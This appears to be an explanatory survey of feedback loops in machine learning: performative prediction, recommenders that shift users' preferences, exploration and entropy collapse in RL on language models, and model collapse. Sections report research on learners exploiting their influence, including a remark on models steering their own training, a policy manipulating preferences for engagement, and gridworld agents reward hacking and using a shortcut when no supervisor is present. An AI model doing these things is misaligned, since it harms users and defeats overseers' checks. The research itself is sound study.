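The theorem covers retraining on only the newest data, and including older data can help predictions settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a navigation app predicts a long wait, so that the average delay in minutes is 50 − 1.5 × the predicted delay. Starting from a prediction of 18, an app that uses only the latest day predicts 23, 15.5 and 26.75, and its predictions keep swinging more widely. An app that averages all the days so far predicts 23, 19.25 and 19.9, and settles at 20. Averaging doesn't stabilize the kettle forecast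 with a factor of 1.2, because each error in that forecast causes another in the same direction.

Abrupt responses to predictions can keep retraining from settling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and help those with a low chance. Suppose a group of similar students all graduate with help and all fail without it, and the school helps them if the predicted chance is below 50%. If the model predicts 0, the school helps, everyone graduates, and the next model predicts 1. The school then stops helping, everyone fails, and the next model predicts 0 again, so no single prediction is stable. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such abrupt responses are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction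 crosses a threshold.

Randomising the predictions can restore stability. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that for yes/no outcomes an algorithm can efficiently find a stable randomised predictor, however abruptly the outcomes respond to the predictions. The proof assumes that predictions affect only the outcomes and not the model's input features.

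### Why a stable model can be a bad one

If the noise in kettle sales doesn't depend on the forecast, 20 is the optimal forecast as well as the stable one. In general, though, a stable model need not be optimal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even when retraining is certain to converge to it.

Their example is abstract, but it fits a shop that gives camping stoves a share θ (between 0 and 1) of its front page. The profit is θz − θ²/2, where z is the demand for stoves. If the shop treats demand as fixed, its best choice is θ = z. But demand depends on the share, with z = 0.75θ. If the shop starts by giving stoves the whole page, it measures a demand of 0.75 and cuts the share to 0.75. Demand then falls to 0.56, so the shop cuts the share again. Each cut is the best choice for the demand just measured,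 but repeated cuts shrink the share toward zero, and profit falls from 0.25 toward zero with it.

Retraining can make a model's error worse even as its predictions come to match the observed frequencies, as an example in Perdomo's 2025 paper shows. When the model predicts that an event has probability p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of only 0.01. But the event then happens 1% of the time, so retraining raises the prediction to 0.01, then to 0.02, and so on up to about 0.5. At that point the predictions match the observed frequency almost exactly, but the average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this problem.

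Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. The same is true of a decoy, but a decoy is wrong about actions the system doesn't take. A stable model can be right about everything in its data, and the mistake is to assume that another model would produce the same data.

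Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the stoves this bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because θ can only range from 0 to 1.

### Learning and steering

An optimal model may also be one that nobody would want. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with suitable numbers filled in, a model that predicts a 50% + θ chance of a click for one group of users produces an actual chance of 70% + 0.2θ. The stable model predicts 75%, and 75% of these users click. The optimal model predicts 83%, although only 77% click. Overstating the chance makes users' behaviour less random, which lowers the squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

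Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish the two ways to lower performative risk. *Learning* fits the current data better, and *steering* moves the data to where the loss is lower. If the loss measures only prediction error, steering makes people more predictable, whether or not this is good for them. The school, by contrast, wants to steer, because it succeeds when a student who was predicted to fail gets help and graduates. It needs a loss based on how many students graduate, since one based on correct predictions would penalise this success.

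### Exploring by deploying models

An engineer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the current data and seeing whether it changes, but whether it is optimal depends on the data that every other model would produce. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats the search for an optimal model as an exploration problem in which each trial requires deploying a model.

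An engineer learns more from a deployment than from a round of a bandit, because the deployment yields records on which the engineer can calculate any other model's loss. The only unknown is how the records would change if that other model were deployed. If the data change smoothly with the model, this shifts the loss by at most Lε times the distance between the two models. Suppose a candidate has a loss of 0.6 on the current data and this limit is 0.1. Its performative risk is then between 0.5 and 0.7. If another model has already achieved 0.4, the engineer can discard the candidate without deploying it.

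The search can still be very slow. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' bound, the part of average regret caused by the data's response shrinks as T^(−1/(d+2)) over T deployments, where d can be as large as the number of parameters. With d = 10, halving this part takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. If the data don't respond, this part vanishes, and sampling noise is the only source of uncertainty left after one deployment. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that the data's response to a traffic app grows with the number of users, so a small app has little to explore in this sense.

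Miller and colleagues propose a two-step method for cases where the form of the response is known. The engineer estimates the distribution map from a set of trial deployments, then optimises as if the estimate were exact. This is another use of certainty equivalence. It needs far fewer trials, but a wrong assumption about how people respond leaves an error that more data won't remove.

### When a learner acts on its influence

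A learning algorithm can end up exploiting its influence on the people or world it learns from, even if nobody intends it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender, for example, could raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

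They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would act on it more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually does so. A recommender that gets credit only for its current prediction gets none for changing the readers it will face next month, so the incentive to change them is present but not revealed.

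To test whether an algorithm hides the incentive, Krueger and colleagues built two *unit tests*, environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no noise in the next round, so a worse prediction now makes the next task easier. The learner passes if it predicts zero for both.

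The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The designers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it passes if it defects.

Learners almost always passed both tests under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a form of meta-learning that trains many learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts their learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the tests, although the loss and rewards were unchanged.

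One explanation for the cooperation is that selection over an interval favours learners whose earlier moves increased their later rewards. A second explanation is needed for agents that cooperated even when selection took place after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is receiving the benefit at the moment of selection. Krueger and colleagues checked these explanations separately. A different outer loop, which rewarded the total over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

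Q-learning failed even without meta-learning. In three of five runs, an agent that ignored future rewards and explored 10% of the time cooperated in roughly 80–90% of rounds. If its previous moves had been evenly split between cooperation and defection, defecting would have earned 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates therefore mix the effect of each move with the effect of the move before it. More random exploration would weaken the correlation between consecutive moves.

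*Context swapping* moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so any investment benefits another learner. This brought most results on both tests close to those of ordinary training, but agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and intervals were very short.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers use the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster and further than ordinary training did. It also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Above about 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, though accuracy also rises when readers become more alike,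 which confounds this comparison. Context swapping did not work here.

The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so it doesn't show how large they are on real platforms. It does show that the method of selection matters even when the objective stays the same. A shop whose recommender learns from single clicks has a similar outer loop if its managers run several versions for a month and keep the one with the most clicks. None of these learners represents its own training, but a model aware of its training could choose outputs to influence what it is later trained on.

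### Changes in users' preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a platform could predict, before deploying a recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They trained a model on logs of what users saw and chose, then used it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new policy. This moves the risky exploration into a simulator, but the simulator's forecasts are reliable only if the logs come from varied policies.

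They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These users drift towards preferences that the recommendations make convenient to hold. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured separately by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

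| Policy | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three values in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy earned the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward ones that were easier to satisfy. The users' eventual choices had no value by their original preferences. Adding the other two values to the objective prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement somewhat. The immediate policy also shifted preferences, though less, so a recommender that ignores the future can still do harm.

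Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be advantageous, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Parts of the mechanism have experimental support. Krueger and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a fake news story made people judge it as more accurate. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard recommender designs treat preferences as fixed. It also finds that mathematical models of these effects have mostly been used to anticipate or control them, with less work on monitoring them in real systems.

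### Changed or discovered?

Suppose a visitor who used to ignore camp-cooking videos now watches them every day. The recommender may have found an interest the visitor always had, the visitor may have tried the videos and discovered a new interest, or repeated exposure may have created the taste. The log would be the same in all three cases, and any of them could also explain why users explored more topics each week in Chen and colleagues' live test.

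Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that logs from a smooth, deterministic predictor may not be enough to identify its causal effect, whereas data from suitably randomised predictions can be. Suppose a shop's system gives a visitor with a past interest of x a display of prominence 2x, and the visitor then clicks 2x times. Clicks might equal 2x regardless of the display, or x plus half the prominence, and both rules fit every record. If the shop raises the prominence by 1 for randomly chosen visitors, they will average half a click more under the second rule and no more under the first.

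Randomisation can show that exposure changed behaviour, but not whether it informed people or altered what they want. An experimenter could describe the videos to a comparison group without showing them repeatedly, or check whether the new habit persists after the recommendations stop. These tests would help, but a lasting habit could still be either a discovery or an induced taste. Carroll and colleagues' baselines don't resolve this either, because a visitor who has discovered a lasting love of camp cooking and one whom the recommender pushed into it look the same when measured against their initial preferences.

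## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers

The correct answer to a mathematics problem does not depend on what a language model writes, unlike a user's tastes, which may change with every recommendation. Problems with checkable answers therefore allow one of the simplest forms of the data-building loop. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the answers that passed more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

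The problem posed to the model is the situation, its whole answer is the action, and it gets a reward only for answers it has written. The courier shop could try each courier once, but a model cannot try every possible page of text. It explores by sampling each answer token by token from its own probabilities, so solutions with very low probability rarely enter the training data.

### When every answer is wrong

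Many systems use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give its score, called the *advantage*, as

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

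If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all 16 answers are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Cui and colleagues discard both kinds of group.

Suppose the model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time. The chance that a group of 16 samples contains a success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so over 98% of the groups for this problem are wasted. With 64 samples the chance is 6.2%, and with 256 it is 23%. If the model solves the problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 4,000 groups of 256 samples contains a success.

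The model can still improve on such a problem, because practice on easier ones may teach it a method that also works on the harder one. Practice on some problems can also make the model worse at others. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 60.8% on the MATH500 test after 3,600 training steps and 0.2% after 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95% to 1%. Accuracy stayed near zero, probably because nearly every group now contained only wrong answers, which gave the model little to learn from to recover.

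### Entropy collapse

A language model's entropy measures how varied its choice of the next token is, averaged over the tokens it writes. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. Without measures to prevent it, entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance.

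They found that one curve fits these runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. At zero entropy, R is b − a, which the curve treats as the ceiling. A model with entropy H can still gain a·(exp(H) − 1). With a = 0.2, that is 13 percentage points at H = 0.5 and only 2 at H = 0.1. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

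Their explanation is that the change in entropy after an update is roughly

−η × the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage,

where η is the learning rate. This is the version for one idealised algorithm, and the one for the ordinary policy gradient is similar. Entropy falls when the model's most likely choices are also its best ones, and rises when a rare choice does well. After pretraining, likely choices are often good, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

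The same analysis implies that training can favour one of two equally good methods. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 40% of its answers and by geometry in 10%, and gets the other 50% wrong. All the correct answers have the same advantage, but under the ordinary policy gradient, the score that determines a method's probability rises in proportion to that probability times the advantage. The score for algebra therefore rises four times as fast as the score for geometry, and geometry falls further behind although it is just as reliable.

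The fitted curve describes runs in which nobody intervened, and Cui and colleagues say it may not be universal. It also can't show that lost entropy causes the plateau, since both could result from the model having learned all it can from its data. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had levelled off. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy.

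High entropy is not a reliable sign of success. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* includes a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71% on MATH500.

Some settings that engineers chose for other reasons also affect exploration. To keep training stable, GRPO usually stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by 20% since the model wrote the batch. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy increased instead of collapsing. The lower limit increases entropy, because it stops training from pushing rare tokens down further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High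 Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves both effects for random rewards, under certain conditions, and also finds them in ordinary training on mathematics.

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that target the tokens with high covariance. *Clip-Cov* leaves a small random selection of them out of the update, and *KL-Cov* penalises changes in their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide from an open-source training library, gives the team's average scores on seven mathematics tests:

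| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Later experience with Clip-Cov is mixed. The run that fell from 60.8% to 0.2% used it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that Clip-Cov slows collapses but doesn't prevent all of them. It also describes a run without Clip-Cov that kept its entropy and whose accuracy fluctuated but didn't collapse.

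Preserving entropy may matter most for later training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with their entropy controls performed better and could still learn when moved to new environments.

### New solutions or better odds on old ones

If a model learns only from answers it already writes, training might just make its good answers more frequent. Researchers call this *sharpening*. They test for it with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

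Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and B in 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem is 96% for the base model and only 56% for the trained model, because the trained model will probably fail all 128 attempts at B. The two models' curves of pass@k against k therefore cross.

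Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found cases in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning where the trained model did better with few attempts per problem but its base model did better with many. On the Minerva mathematics test, a trained model with 32 billion parameters did better with one attempt, but its base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128. In one of their own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

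A base model might reach the right number by luck given enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. They also raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly, but the base model still did better, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

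They concluded that the base model sets the limit for current training methods. Their most direct evidence, that the base model gives a high probability to the trained model's answers, comes from only two problems. They also left open whether much more training could change the result. ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued that it could. The Nvidia team trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

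Work from 2026 suggests that training can add solutions and lose them at the same time:

- *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested nine public models, including four that earlier papers had used as primary evidence of sharpening. Only one narrowly showed a statistically significant crossover, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. Real crossovers may still exist, but sampling noise can produce apparent ones.
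- In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve, but it newly solved 5.4%. A small net change can therefore hide larger changes in both directions.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@256 is already above 99.99%, so more practice can hardly raise it. When the researchers restricted updates to the group of problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on easier problems could lower it.
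- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the starting point matters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what it knew.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about a billion parameters through training on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. This is an expansion by the definition in *RL Excursions*. Bangera and Gupta call it sharpening, because the model's internal signals distinguished correct from faulty reasoning no better after training than before. The two findings are compatible, since a model could learn to find more solutions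 without getting better at spotting errors.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle no answer is strictly new. In practice, the model must be able to find the answer in a feasible number of attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the problem has become solvable for practical purposes.

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, so the findings of 2025 can't set a lasting limit on what such systems can do. But larger base models, reinforcement learning and more search for each problem could all have contributed, and the proofs don't show which did.

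### The base model's coverage as a limit

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove when a base model makes exploration feasible. They measure the base model's coverage by C, the best policy's coverage ratio, calculated with the base model in place of a fixed log. If the best policy gives a certain answer half the time and the base model gives it once in two million attempts, C is at least a million. It then takes roughly C samples from the base model to get a good answer by chance.

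Foster and colleagues separate two costs, the number of answers the system generates and the number it has checked or rated. An existing algorithm that deliberately explores can learn from few ratings even if C is huge. But no known method carries out its updates efficiently, and Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm in their framework can avoid generating many answers. In a simplified form, the number it must generate is at least proportional to the smaller of

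C and exp(1/(2β)),

unless it has a large share of all possible answers rated. Here β is the penalty for moving away from the base model, and rewards range over one unit. With β = 0.05, the second quantity is about 22,000. A smaller penalty lets the best policy differ more from the base model, but it also raises the limit on how long the search may take.

The proof uses one problem with a single good answer that the base model hardly ever writes. The algorithm may also sample from modified versions of the model, but a modification makes the good answer likely only if its direction is almost exactly right. The algorithm must therefore either search through a set of directions that grows exponentially with the number of features or draw about C answers from the base model.

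This supports the view that the base model matters, but it doesn't prove that training can only sharpen. The theorem considers just one problem, so the model can't learn a useful method from easier ones. It also covers only models that adjust a linear function of fixed features, which is like training only the last layer of a network.

Exploring step by step can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each right half the time. If the best policy always succeeds, C is 2²⁰, or about a million, but the ratio for a single step is 2. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm's computation can depend on the single-step ratio instead of C if the algorithm can restart from partial answers and the best policy has a suitable form. Go-Explore gained a similar advantage by returning to saved game states.

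### Rewards for different answers

*Outcome-based exploration*, a method Song developed with Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos and describes in *Harnessing Additional Feedback in LLM Post-Training*, adds a visit-count bonus based on how often each final answer to a problem has appeared. Counting whole solutions would be useless because a model rarely writes the same one twice, but many different solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same number.

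The motivation was evidence that training on some problems interfered with solving others. If problems were independent, training should never lower pass@k, because an unsolved problem would produce no update and a solved one would only become easier. In the experiments, however, the model eventually solved fewer training questions than its base model. As its answers to solved problems became less varied, it also tried fewer different answers to unsolved ones.

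The simplest version of the bonus increased exploration during training, but its benefits did not carry over well to new problems. Song and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, such as the average bonus of the other answers in the group, so that overused answers received a penalty. With this change, the model lost diversity more slowly on test problems and reached a higher peak accuracy.

A second version penalises repetition within the current group. In a group of k answers, each answer loses 1/k for every other answer with the same result. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, with 12 giving the result 7, three giving 9 and one giving 13. The model would learn nothing from this group under ordinary GRPO. With the penalty, each 7 loses 0.69, each 9 loses 0.13 and the 13 loses nothing. Training therefore moves the model away from 7, although the penalty doesn't indicate which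 untried result is correct. In the experiments, this version produced more diverse answers at the end of training than the historical count did, but its peak accuracy was lower.

Both versions treat two solutions as the same if they end in the same number, even if one uses algebra and the other geometry. They are also of little use for proofs, where the final statement is known in advance. An alternative is to compare a model's internal representations of its answers. If the vector φ describes an answer and the matrix Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over earlier answers, plus a small constant on its diagonal, a measure of novelty is

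√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ).

After n similar answers, the bonus for another one like them is about 1/√n, like a bonus based on visit counts. It stays large for an answer that points in a new direction. Tuyls and colleagues used a bonus of this kind in 2025, based on a pretrained model's hidden states.

The same measure can decide which answers to have rated, which matters when the rater is a person or a slow proof checker. Foster and colleagues use it this way in their SpannerSampling algorithm. The base model generates many pairs of answers, and the algorithm requests ratings for a pair only if the difference between its two answers is unlike the differences in pairs already rated. The number of ratings in this phase stays below a fixed limit however many answers the model generates. The full algorithm needs few ratings, and its computing time grows with C, as the lower bound requires. Foster and colleagues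 also prove that, in their setting, adding an exploration bonus to the training objective alone can't achieve both this few ratings and this computing time, so the additional search has to take place when the model generates answers.

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues applied active choice to people's preferences. They used uncertainty about a learned model of those preferences to select pairs of answers for people to compare, with a method similar to Thompson sampling. People therefore rated pairs that could change the model's predictions, rather than pairs whose outcome it could already predict.

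### Lock-in in small gridworlds

A capable model can also settle on a poor strategy because it finds one quickly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid environments described in text. The prompts listed the possible moves but not the goal. They tracked both the reward used in training and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted.

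In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size instead learned to step back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the models used it when the supervisor was away. In Island Navigation, many models walked into the water, which ended the episode and let them avoid the penalty for further steps.

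Several attempts to increase exploration did not fix this:

- A prompt that asked the model to consider unexplored areas made it explore more at first, but it still settled on the shortcut.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the final strategies unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 made the model write incoherent text.
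- Scoring individual steps instead of whole episodes did not help either.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models' initial competence prevents exploration, because they pursue the nearest reward before they discover anything better. But their figures suggest that the reward is a large part of the problem. In Boat Race, the trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points of reward by going back and forth, with a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task earned 24 points, with a hidden score of 48. The two strategies earn almost the same reward, so a model that tried laps would have had little reason to prefer them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward when nobody is watching, so a model that had tried everything would still choose it. The tests of prompts and longer histories both used this environment.

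Island Navigation is better evidence of an exploration failure because its reward matches what the designers want. One run of the largest model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but the success was not stable across runs. The entropy bonus and the step-by-step scoring failed here too. An entropy bonus encourages variation in single tokens, but reaching the goal takes a consistent series of moves, much as in the deep-sea grid.

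### Search that narrows to one family

Some systems keep training while they search for the best solution to a single problem. In Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Evolving in Thought Space*, a small model proposes changes to earlier programs, and a larger model, which is not trained, writes the code. A test scores each new program, an archive stores the successful ones, and the small model learns from the scores. When choosing which programs to develop further, the system gives rarely used ones a bonus similar to the one in UCB1.

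On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, the system scored 91.89, above the best human result of 89.10. It found its best program in the 27th of 30 rounds. In the last three rounds, every program it chose to develop descended from one program found in round 20. Those three rounds produced 384 new programs, of which 341 were valid. Seventeen made small improvements on their immediate parent (12 in the first round, 4 in the second and 1 in the third), but none beat the round-27 program.

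Selection tends to produce a common ancestor eventually, so a common ancestor alone doesn't prove that a search has become too narrow. The similarity of the programs is stronger evidence. On a scale where 1 means identical, the typical similarity between a valid new program and its parent reached 0.96 in the last round, compared with 0.32 for random pairs from the archive.

The same narrowing appeared on three other tasks. On one, speeding up a GPU program, the system set no record in its last five rounds. On the other two, progress stopped for seven rounds and four rounds respectively, then resumed, so a search that looks stuck may still improve. With few runs per task, the researchers could not separate the effects of training, the choice of parents and noise in the scores. One run also lost 167 attempts to service failures during its plateau.

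They also found that training can lead the small model to undervalue a good idea. In one round of the packing task, the small model proposed the same technique twice from the same parent. The larger model wrote working code for one proposal, which scored 91.3, but made an error in the code for the other, which scored zero. Training therefore rewarded one proposal and penalised the other, although the difference in score came from the code.

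## Self-training and self-play without outside data

In most of the loops in the previous section, people supplied the problems and a program checked the answers. Some systems do more themselves, by training on examples that an earlier version wrote, playing against copies of themselves, setting their own problems or grading their own answers. Each of these methods removes outside data that could have corrected the system's errors.

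### The simplest collapse

Suppose a camping shop wants a model of how much hikers' rucksacks weigh. It weighs m rucksacks and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, setting the mean to the sample average and the variance to the average squared distance from it. It then throws the measurements away, draws m new weights from the fitted distribution, fits a new distribution to them, and repeats.

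The fitted variance is slightly too small on average. Measured from the true mean, the average squared distance would equal the true variance σ² in expectation. The fit measures distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the records, and this lowers the expected result by σ²/m. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/m, and after n rounds it is

(1 − 1/m)ⁿ · σ².

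With m = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and half of all runs keep less than about 13%. The fitted mean also drifts from the true mean. By round 100 its expected squared error is 63% of σ², which equals the average variance lost. Eventually the model produces nearly the same weight every time, and that weight is typically as far from the true mean as the weight of one randomly chosen rucksack.

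Correcting the variance estimate by dividing by m − 1 instead of m doesn't prevent this. The correction keeps the expected variance constant, but only because the variance grows very large in a few runs. Half the runs still keep less than about 36% of their initial variance after 100 rounds, because each round adds sampling noise that later rounds can't remove.

Rare cases disappear first. A sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing something that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and if the sample misses it, a model that only copies observed frequencies will never produce it again.

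Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. Later models predicted real text less well, and their own text became repetitive. The decline was minor when each model was also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

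### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) observed that models trained repeatedly on their own output collapse when the old data are discarded. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the last, but stays below a fixed limit if all the data accumulate. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models and other generative models.

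The rucksack model shows why. If the shop keeps everything, the new batch in round n makes up only 1/n of the store. Each round then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(mn²), which approaches 1 so fast that, with m = 100, about 98.4% of the variance remains no matter how long the loop runs.

New measurements also help, even if the shop discards its old data. If each round's 100 records include one newly weighed rucksack, the expected variance settles at about 66% of the true value, and with ten it settles at about 95%. The number of real records matters more than their share, since ten among 10,000 also keep the expected variance at about 95% of the true value.

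Later work tested stricter conditions. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size, as a developer with a fixed budget would. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that in a regression problem, the error could stop falling as the dataset grew, even if only 1% of the data was synthetic. The results are compatible, because an error can stay bounded without approaching zero.

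*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites Hector Zenil's argument that a loop degenerates if its share of outside information falls to zero. In the rucksack model, the share of real measurements also falls to zero when the shop keeps everything, yet nearly all the variance remains, so the share of real data alone doesn't determine whether a loop degenerates. The survey concludes that fully closed loops degrade, that no practical system needs to be fully closed, and that nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

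*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) describes synthetic data and language-model judges as now standard components of frontier models. Developers have little reason to delete older text when they add synthetic text, so accumulation under a fixed budget is probably the closest match to how they train large models. Systems that write a new set of problems for every round are closer to replacement.

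### Blind spots of self-play

In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself. The copies provide opponents of suitable strength, and the rules determine who won, so the results stay accurate however many rounds the system plays. But the data cover only the positions that these players reach. If both players misjudge a type of position and neither steers towards it, their games won't reveal the mistake.

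Designers therefore add variety. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, note that AlphaZero adds random noise to its choice of moves and that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained with randomly varied game properties. Such noise helps players reach positions a few unusual moves away. It rarely produces a long, consistent plan that both players consider bad, for the same reason that random moves rarely reach the chest in the deep-sea grid.

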